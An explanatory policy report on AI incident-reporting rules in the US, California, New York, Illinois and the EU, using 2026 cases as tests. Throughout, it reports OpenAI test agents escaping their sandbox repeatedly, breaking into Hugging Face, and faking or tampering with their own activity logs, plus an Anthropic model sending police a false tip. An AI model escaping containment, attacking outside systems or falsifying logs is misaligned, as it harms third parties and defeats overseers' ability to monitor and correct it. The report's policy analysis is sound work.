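OpenAI's first response in July shows why finding the root cause matters. Its staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents got back on the internet the next day by another route. The fixes hadn't addressed the cause of the escapes, which was that the agents were stuck on tasks they couldn't solve.

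For reporting, the agencies ask companies to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The document creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. All of this is voluntary. In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The document asks companies to receive reports from victims and coordinate with them, but victims cannot make companies do so.

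NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, still listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

### The demand for immediate disclosure

The White House went further than the three agencies, at least in its language. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures by demanding that developers report such incidents "immediately" and repair any damage without delay. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process that would cover both attacks on models and models that misbehave by themselves. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building the system.

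A task force's demand isn't a law, and in September the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general US duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear obligation to tell anyone.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, would leave much of this gap open. It would require large developers to report a short list of events, including loss of control over a model, but only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. As written, the requirement would probably not cover any of the three cases above.

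The exception makes sense because testers try to make models misbehave, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. But that reason no longer applies once a test affects somebody outside it. A better exception would cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

"Immediately" also needs a starting point. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but nine days after the break-in began. Whether that counts as immediate depends on whether time is measured from the event or from its detection. If it is measured from detection, a company with poor monitoring could comply even if its victims wait months to be told.

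### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI, came out on 18 September 2026, a few weeks before the federal practices. Kara argues that existing rules don't reliably ensure that companies report serious incidents, allow independent investigations and share the lessons. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify the authorities under European rules, but those rules don't require an outside investigation.

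The left-hand column of this table lists the brief's recommendations, and the right-hand column matches each with a fact from the 2026 cases.

| Recommendation | A relevant fact |
|---|---|
| 1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | An OpenAI agent tried and failed to get online two months before the Hugging Face attack |
| 2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | All three cases happened during tests |
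| 3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose the period that METR examined |
| 4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face couldn't tell whose model had attacked it |
| 5. Specify which data developers must preserve | Agents tried to tamper with logs |
| 6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports | Police criticised Anthropic after it reported its own model |
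| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Agents were back online a day after OpenAI resumed testing |

Only the seventh recommendation, to follow up on repairs, directly requires a link between tools. A company could satisfy the first six by filing good reports without changing anything. Following up would give a regulator a reason to ask, for example, whether OpenAI had since tested what its agents do when a task is impossible.

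The first recommendation could create a lot of work. If there really were hundreds or thousands of escapes in one summer, there were presumably far more failed attempts, and a regulator who received a full report on each would learn little. Companies could instead report counts of minor near misses and write full accounts only of the worst. METR has proposed something similar for companies' own records, with systematic logging of incidents and in-depth investigation of the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

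### Candour and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, which safeguards fell short, and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that the same facts would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case against the company. OpenAI's technical report, for example, records that staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Other developers can learn from this account, but a lawyer for Hugging Face could also use it against OpenAI.

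Merken and Scarcella describe several ways a report might be used. The Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly allowed its AI to commit a crime. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their products' safety. That power also gives companies a reason to be candid, because concealing a known danger may itself be deceptive. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

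A hypothetical company finds an incident that nobody else knows about. It expects to lose $10 million in lawsuits if it reports the incident, and $30 million if it keeps quiet and someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs $6 million on average, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. A safe harbour could change this by reducing the cost of reporting to, say, $5 million. Better logs and tracing could also change it, by making discovery more likely. At a 40% chance of discovery, silence costs $12 million on average, and the company reports even without a safe harbour. GovAI's fourth and fifth recommendations therefore give companies some of the same incentive to report as its safe harbour does, without taking anything away from victims.

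The three cases don't show how strongly the fear of liability deters companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had made the attack public and told law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that companies will come forward voluntarily, since the police had treated the false tip as spam and apparently didn't know where it came from. But Anthropic was also about to offer its shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose its problems. The evidence also doesn't include companies that stayed silent.

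A safe harbour could protect the report, so that a plaintiff can't use the document in court but can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. Alternatively, it could protect the conduct, so that the company escapes some or all of the penalties for what it did. GovAI recommends only a pilot, and the summary of its brief doesn't specify which kind of protection it would offer.

American aviation uses both kinds. Plaintiffs can't use the NTSB's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use the facts its investigators gathered. Pilots who report their own violations to NASA's confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but not if the violation was deliberate or criminal, or led to an accident.

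Those limits would suit AI fairly well. When an agent tries and fails to leave its sandbox, there is no victim to compensate, so a regulator gives up little by promising not to penalise the company that reports it. The break-in at Hugging Face did have a victim, and protecting OpenAI from liability would have left Hugging Face to cover its own losses from OpenAI's test. Keeping only the root-cause analysis out of court would have left Hugging Face's claim for compensation largely intact.

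A company could abuse even a narrow safe harbour by putting every damaging fact into its protected report and then arguing that nobody may use those facts. The rule would have to leave the original logs and messages open to courts, which makes it more important to specify which data developers must keep. It should also exclude companies that report late or leave out what they knew, since the protection is meant to encourage candour with regulators.

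## California's law on frontier AI transparency

The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required frontier developers to report some incidents since 1 January 2026. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and it protects some employees who raise safety concerns.

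The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

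Newsom then commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They based their principles on "trust but verify" and, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), gave priority to "public-facing transparency requirements". In July 2025, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow their approach (press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

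In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because developers have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the developers claim. In Reagan's treaties, verification meant inspectors at missile sites. SB 53 sets out the disclosures in detail but provides for no inspectors or compulsory audits.

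### Who has to do what

The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

Most of these duties concern *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

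- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

| Duty | Which developers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large only | The public |
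| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large only | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Protect whistleblowers | All, but only large ones must set up an anonymous internal channel | Managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities |

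In the framework, a large developer describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. The developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework. The model card at DEF CON in 2024 served a similar purpose, since a flaw there was behaviour that contradicted the documentation.

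The transparency report is due by the day of release, and a system card can serve as one. In it, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. It may redact trade secrets or security details if it explains why, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

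A model used only inside the company needs no transparency report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so the law didn't entitle the public to a summary of its risks, and the state could expect at most a confidential one.

The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous but legal practice seems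 to get no protection from SB 53.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

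The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3 Codex model, according to Fortune (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because, he said, the law basically requires only that a developer adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

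### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
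4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Deception is the only type of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone suffers harm. If criminals stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until it had led to an injury.

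A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or propose a fix, and may amend the report later.

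From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports.

### Why officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't count

Nobody was hurt in the attack and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only kind of incident that could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the July facts with the definition of a deception incident and concluded that reporting was arguably not required. More evidence came out in August. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the local news site Mission Local.

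| What the definition requires | Reason to think the attack met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception against the developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents faked parts of their logs | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| Not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test measured hacking skill, not deception | It was still an evaluation, with safeguards switched off |
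| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded control, two of the law's three kinds of dangerous conduct | The financial harm was limited, nobody was injured, and most new models are more capable anyway |

The faked logs make the evidence of deception stronger than it looked in July. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI hadn't designed the test to make its agents deceive anyone. The exception is worded more narrowly than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The third condition is the hardest to meet, and reasonable officials could disagree about it. An incident has to meet all three conditions to be reportable, so doubt about any one gives a developer grounds not to report it.

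Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to a transcript from CalMatters, but he didn't go through the definition. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't have to report this one.

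Officials may have considered only physical and financial harm. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits incidents involving deception, the only kind that could have applied. Public statements by Snow and the spokesperson don't show whether Cal OES considered deception.

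Arnold and Llerena also find the definition circular. Deciding whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event demonstrates greater catastrophic risk, often takes an investigation, but the report is meant to give the state the information it needs to start one. At the August hearing, an OpenAI representative said the company was still finalising its investigation and couldn't yet classify the incident legally. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack about three weeks earlier, so if the incident was reportable, the 15 days had already run out.

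A broader definition would have mattered more for the earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the day after it told Hugging Face, much faster than the law would have required. But in late May, one of its teams had noticed the agents' first escape. If that escape had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by about 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. GovAI's proposal to make developers report near misses is aimed at such warnings.

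The attack may still have legal consequences in California. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of models getting around oversight. A developer that ignored its framework could be fined even for an incident it had no duty to report.

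### Is the law narrow enough, or too narrow?

Supporters of SB 53 see its modest requirements as an advantage. AI changes faster than legislators can write technical rules, so a law that prescribed particular tests might soon require the wrong ones. For this reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Brookings describes the aim as collecting evidence for future rules without freezing a valuable technology. Singer and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a dilemma, because acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks.

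There is also a political argument for the more modest law, which may be worth more than an ambitious one that never takes effect. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047, and Wiener told KQED that the second one had to be something the governor would sign. However, Wiener also believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

Critics object mainly to the lack of verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For example, a developer might publish a framework promising that a program will monitor every internal test. If staff leave the program off for one test, probably only an employee will know.

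The first year gives this objection some support. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Snow acknowledged that the state knew about that summer's incidents from voluntary disclosures, which Bauer-Kahan thought were probably more helpful than anything the law would produce.

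The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The arguments for a modest law are mostly arguments against telling developers how to build and test their models. They don't justify collecting little information about what goes wrong, since the law is meant to produce evidence. They also don't rule out an outside check on whether a developer followed its own framework, which wouldn't make any technical rule harder to change. A better argument against broader reporting is that officials could receive more reports than they can read, but requiring only a short first notice, with details on request, would limit the work for developers and officials.

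Singer and colleagues also want California to go further than SB 53, which they call a critical first step. They ask the state to strengthen the institutions that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They stress that early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should triage incident reports, will shape the law for years. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in these decisions. One writer is now at Cal OES, another is at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. Their jobs give them useful knowledge of the subject but also a reason to favour improving the law over replacing it.

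OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web). In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors. One creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to make verification compulsory and whether to widen incident reporting.

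### Which links the text requires

SB 53 does the most to connect test findings with fixes. A large developer must describe in its framework how it applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments", and how it reviews those results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Because the developer must comply with its framework, the attorney general can enforce any link between results and safeguards that the framework describes. But no result automatically blocks a release, and the law lets a developer commit to very little in its framework.

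The law lets developers plan their own testing. It doesn't mention red teaming or require tests for any particular danger. Developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives them a reason to do fewer assessments so that they have fewer findings to report. However, a developer's framework limits how far it can cut back without breaking the law.

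The law does not require developers to change their frameworks or tests after an incident. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". They must also describe what triggers an update, but they do not have to include incidents. A developer could promise in its framework to run new tests after every critical incident, and the state could then enforce that promise.

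The state's own annual review has a similar gap. Every year, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that caused trouble in 2026. Snow told the hearing that Cal OES was evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if changes were needed.

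Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report could show attackers a weakness they can still exploit. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Everyone else will depend on the anonymised summaries. Readers can't use these to match an incident to the transparency report for the same model, so they can't find out whether the developer had predicted the failure or whether the next version has the same problem.

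### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted similar laws, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference is who can adjust the rules. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The only incident-reporting regulations that SB 53 mentions would let developers comply by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict.

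Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit and framework requirements take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

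Illinois also shortens the reporting deadline from California's 15 days to 72 hours. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the 72 hours run from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't put off the deadline until it is certain, as it might try to do in California, where the period starts on "discovering" an incident.

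But a shorter deadline only helps if the event is reportable. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the doubts about whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable would probably arise in New York and Illinois too.

### The harms the law leaves out

Most of the harms in the public incident databases fall outside SB 53. A chatbot that invents legal citations, a coding agent that deletes a customer's database and a face-recognition app that misidentifies someone all fall far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. Unfair treatment doesn't meet the threshold either, however many people it affects. If an employer's AI tool rejected 100,000 qualified women, the harm would be enormous, but it would not be a critical safety incident.

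The law's definition of catastrophic risk might exclude even mass deaths. Suppose a chatbot gave thousands of patients the same wrong drug dose, and 1,000 of them died. These deaths would probably fall outside the definition because bad medical advice isn't help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. The patients also got the advice in separate conversations, and the definition covers only harm from "a single incident".

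SB 53 regulates developers, so a hospital, bank or government office that only uses a model has no duties under it. Other laws cover some of these uses. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws concern problems such as bias and discrimination, and contrasts them with New York's law, which focuses on catastrophes. California's legislators also chose not to cover smaller companies whose models are behind the frontier. They acknowledged in the law's findings that such models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

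## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers ordinary uses of AI that California's SB 53 does not, such as hiring tools and welfare checks, as well as the most capable models. It has separate rules for each. One set applies to *high-risk systems*, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and border control. The other applies to *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, the Act's term for something close to frontier models.

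As written, the Act connects the four tools more thoroughly than SB 53 or the North American rules for government AI do. But the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, a few days before most of them were due to start.

### A high-risk system, step by step

The Act calls developers "providers". A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product whose safety EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. US agencies left about half of their triage tools below the high-impact threshold, often because a person makes the final decision. Amsterdam's Smart Check scored each welfare applicant on personal data, so it would almost certainly count as profiling and be high-risk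 under the Act, even though an officer checked every flag.

Suppose a Dutch city buys a similar tool from a software firm in 2028. The Act's 2024 text would take them through six steps.

1. Under Article 9, the firm identifies the tool's foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It chooses measures to reduce them and tests the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance.
2. Under Article 13, it gives the city instructions that cover the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could do harm.
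3. Under Article 27, the city writes a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses the tool.
4. Under Article 49, the firm registers the tool in an EU database and the city registers its use.
5. Under Articles 26 and 72, the city monitors the tool, and the firm collects and analyses data on its performance. The city must suspend use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.
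6. Under Article 73, the firm reports any serious incident to the national authority that supervises the market.

Article 9 doesn't require anyone to attack the system. Tests against preset metrics are useful, but they can miss problems nobody thought to measure, as happened with parents in Amsterdam.

In its impact assessment, the city describes how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how staff will oversee the tool, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Article 27 requires the city to take the firm's instructions into account when it describes the possible harms. If the firm states there that the tool is less accurate for people with several short-term jobs, the city has to consider what that means for its applicants. The city can therefore use test results in its impact assessment, as long as the firm puts them in the instructions.

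The city sends its results to the supervising authority, not to the firm. If the city realises that many of its applicants speak little Dutch, Article 27 doesn't require it to tell the firm, even though the firm could then add such people to its next test. The city doesn't have to consult the applicants either. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, which is weaker than the advisory role that Amsterdam's Participation Council already had.

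Only some deployers must carry out this assessment. They include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants doesn't have to, although recruitment is on the high-risk list.

The Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft template for the form in November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Deployers will have to use the final version and update the assessment if relevant details change.

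### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model has to evaluate it, including by "adversarial testing", the Act's term for red teaming. The developer also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

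Most of the detail on Article 55 is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

A developer that follows the Code starts by identifying the systemic risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then evaluates the model for each risk it has identified, decides whether the risks are acceptable and sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a "model report". The risk assessment therefore determines what the developer tests, whereas SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to link the two.

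The Code also tells developers to consider past serious incidents and near misses when they identify risks, and it suggests incident databases as a source. Developers normally also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

### What applies in December 2026

The postponement came in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says the official reason was a lack of technical standards and of approved bodies to check systems against them.

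| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Developers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers of Annex III systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Registration, monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 49, 72 and 73) | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Formally in force, but probably with no practical effect yet |
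| Evaluation, risk assessment and incident reports (Article 55) | Developers of models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The third row is odd because of how the EU wrote the delay. *Article 113*, the Act's timetable, postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. The articles on registration, monitoring and incident reports are in other parts of the Act, so they still apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has little effect until the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk apply.

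### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

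The definition is broader than California's in that it includes violations of rights, such as discrimination. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that it requires actual harm, so near misses don't count.

| What happened | High-risk system, under Article 73 | Model with systemic risk, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
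| A "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These periods are maximums. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended, requires a developer to report as soon as it has established that a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. The 15 days run from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If this means a deployer's knowledge can start the period, a developer that hears from a city that uses its system 12 days after the city noticed the problem has three days left. The developer may send an incomplete report first and finish it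 later.

Under the Code, the period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

The number of rights violations that must be reported will depend partly on guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft would require reports only for large-scale interference with rights. A recruitment tool that systematically discriminates would have to be reported, but a single unfair rejection probably wouldn't. This would spare authorities thousands of individual complaints,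 although such complaints are often the first sign of a pattern.

### What has to change after a report

Article 73 links incidents to assessments more directly than any other rule in these cases. After reporting an incident, the developer must investigate without delay, and the investigation must include "a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". The developer may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. The supervising authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

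Revising a system's whole risk assessment is a separate duty from assessing one incident. It comes from Article 9, which requires developers to repeat their risk management throughout the system's life and consider data from monitoring after sale. Neither Article 9 nor the article on incidents requires a new test after every incident, but without one a developer would struggle to show that its corrective action worked.

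Suppose the welfare tool wrongly flags hundreds of people in Rotterdam, and Utrecht uses the same tool. If the firm concludes that the tool breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the firm to correct the problem and inform its deployers, including Utrecht. The incident doesn't automatically require Utrecht to update its own impact assessment. Utrecht must do so only if it considers any part out of date.

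The Code links incidents to assessments for general-purpose models. A developer has to update its model report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. The Code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. An accident at one company could therefore oblige a competitor to reassess its own model, which would probably require new evaluations. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

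However, the developer judges whether an incident has weakened its case. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups argued that the heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office can already demand information, run its own evaluations and order corrections, so it may mainly need more staff and expertise.

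### When a model fails inside another company's product

Many high-risk systems will run on another company's general-purpose model. Suppose 20 software firms each sell a recruitment tool based on the same model. The developer then updates the model, and the new version rates applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower. As a result, each tool wrongly rejects 50 people.

Under the high-risk rules, each software firm is responsible for its own tool. It might decide that 50 rejections aren't a large-scale interference with rights and report nothing. The model has harmed 1,000 people, but each of the 20 firms can see only its own 50. Sidhu and colleagues list a version of this problem as unsolved, asking how to count an incident when the harm from one model is spread across many separate deployments.

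If one firm does investigate, it might fix its own tool by hiding names from the model. This would satisfy Article 73 for that tool, but the other 19 would still have the problem. Article 73 doesn't require the firm to tell the model's developer. The developer has its own duty to report serious incidents, but it can't report one it hasn't heard about.

Information flows more reliably in the other direction. Article 53 requires the developer to give software firms documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, which the firms can use in their own risk assessments. But the documentation won't mention the bias if the developer doesn't know about it.

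Some provisions narrow the gap. Under the Code, developers should make it easy for software firms and users to report serious incidents to them. National authorities must pass every serious incident they learn of to the Commission, so the AI Office could notice that several reports involve the same model. If an authority can't finish an investigation without information about the model, the Act's 2024 text lets the authority ask the AI Office to get it. When one company makes both the model and the product, some incident reports go directly to the AI Office.

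All of this depends on someone first reporting the incident and naming the model. Automated monitors won't always report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. A simple remedy would be to require each firm to name the underlying model in its incident report and send a copy to the model's developer. The Commission could then add up small numbers of similar cases, even if none looked serious alone.

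### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But this doesn't prove that the Act required OpenAI to report it, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incident.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 concerns models already on the market. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, so on this view OpenAI had no clear duty to report. Küsters considers this a structural gap because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

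The argument covers only one of the two models involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. OpenAI has described the unreleased model as mainly responsible, but Article 55 doesn't limit the duty to incidents caused mainly by a released model.

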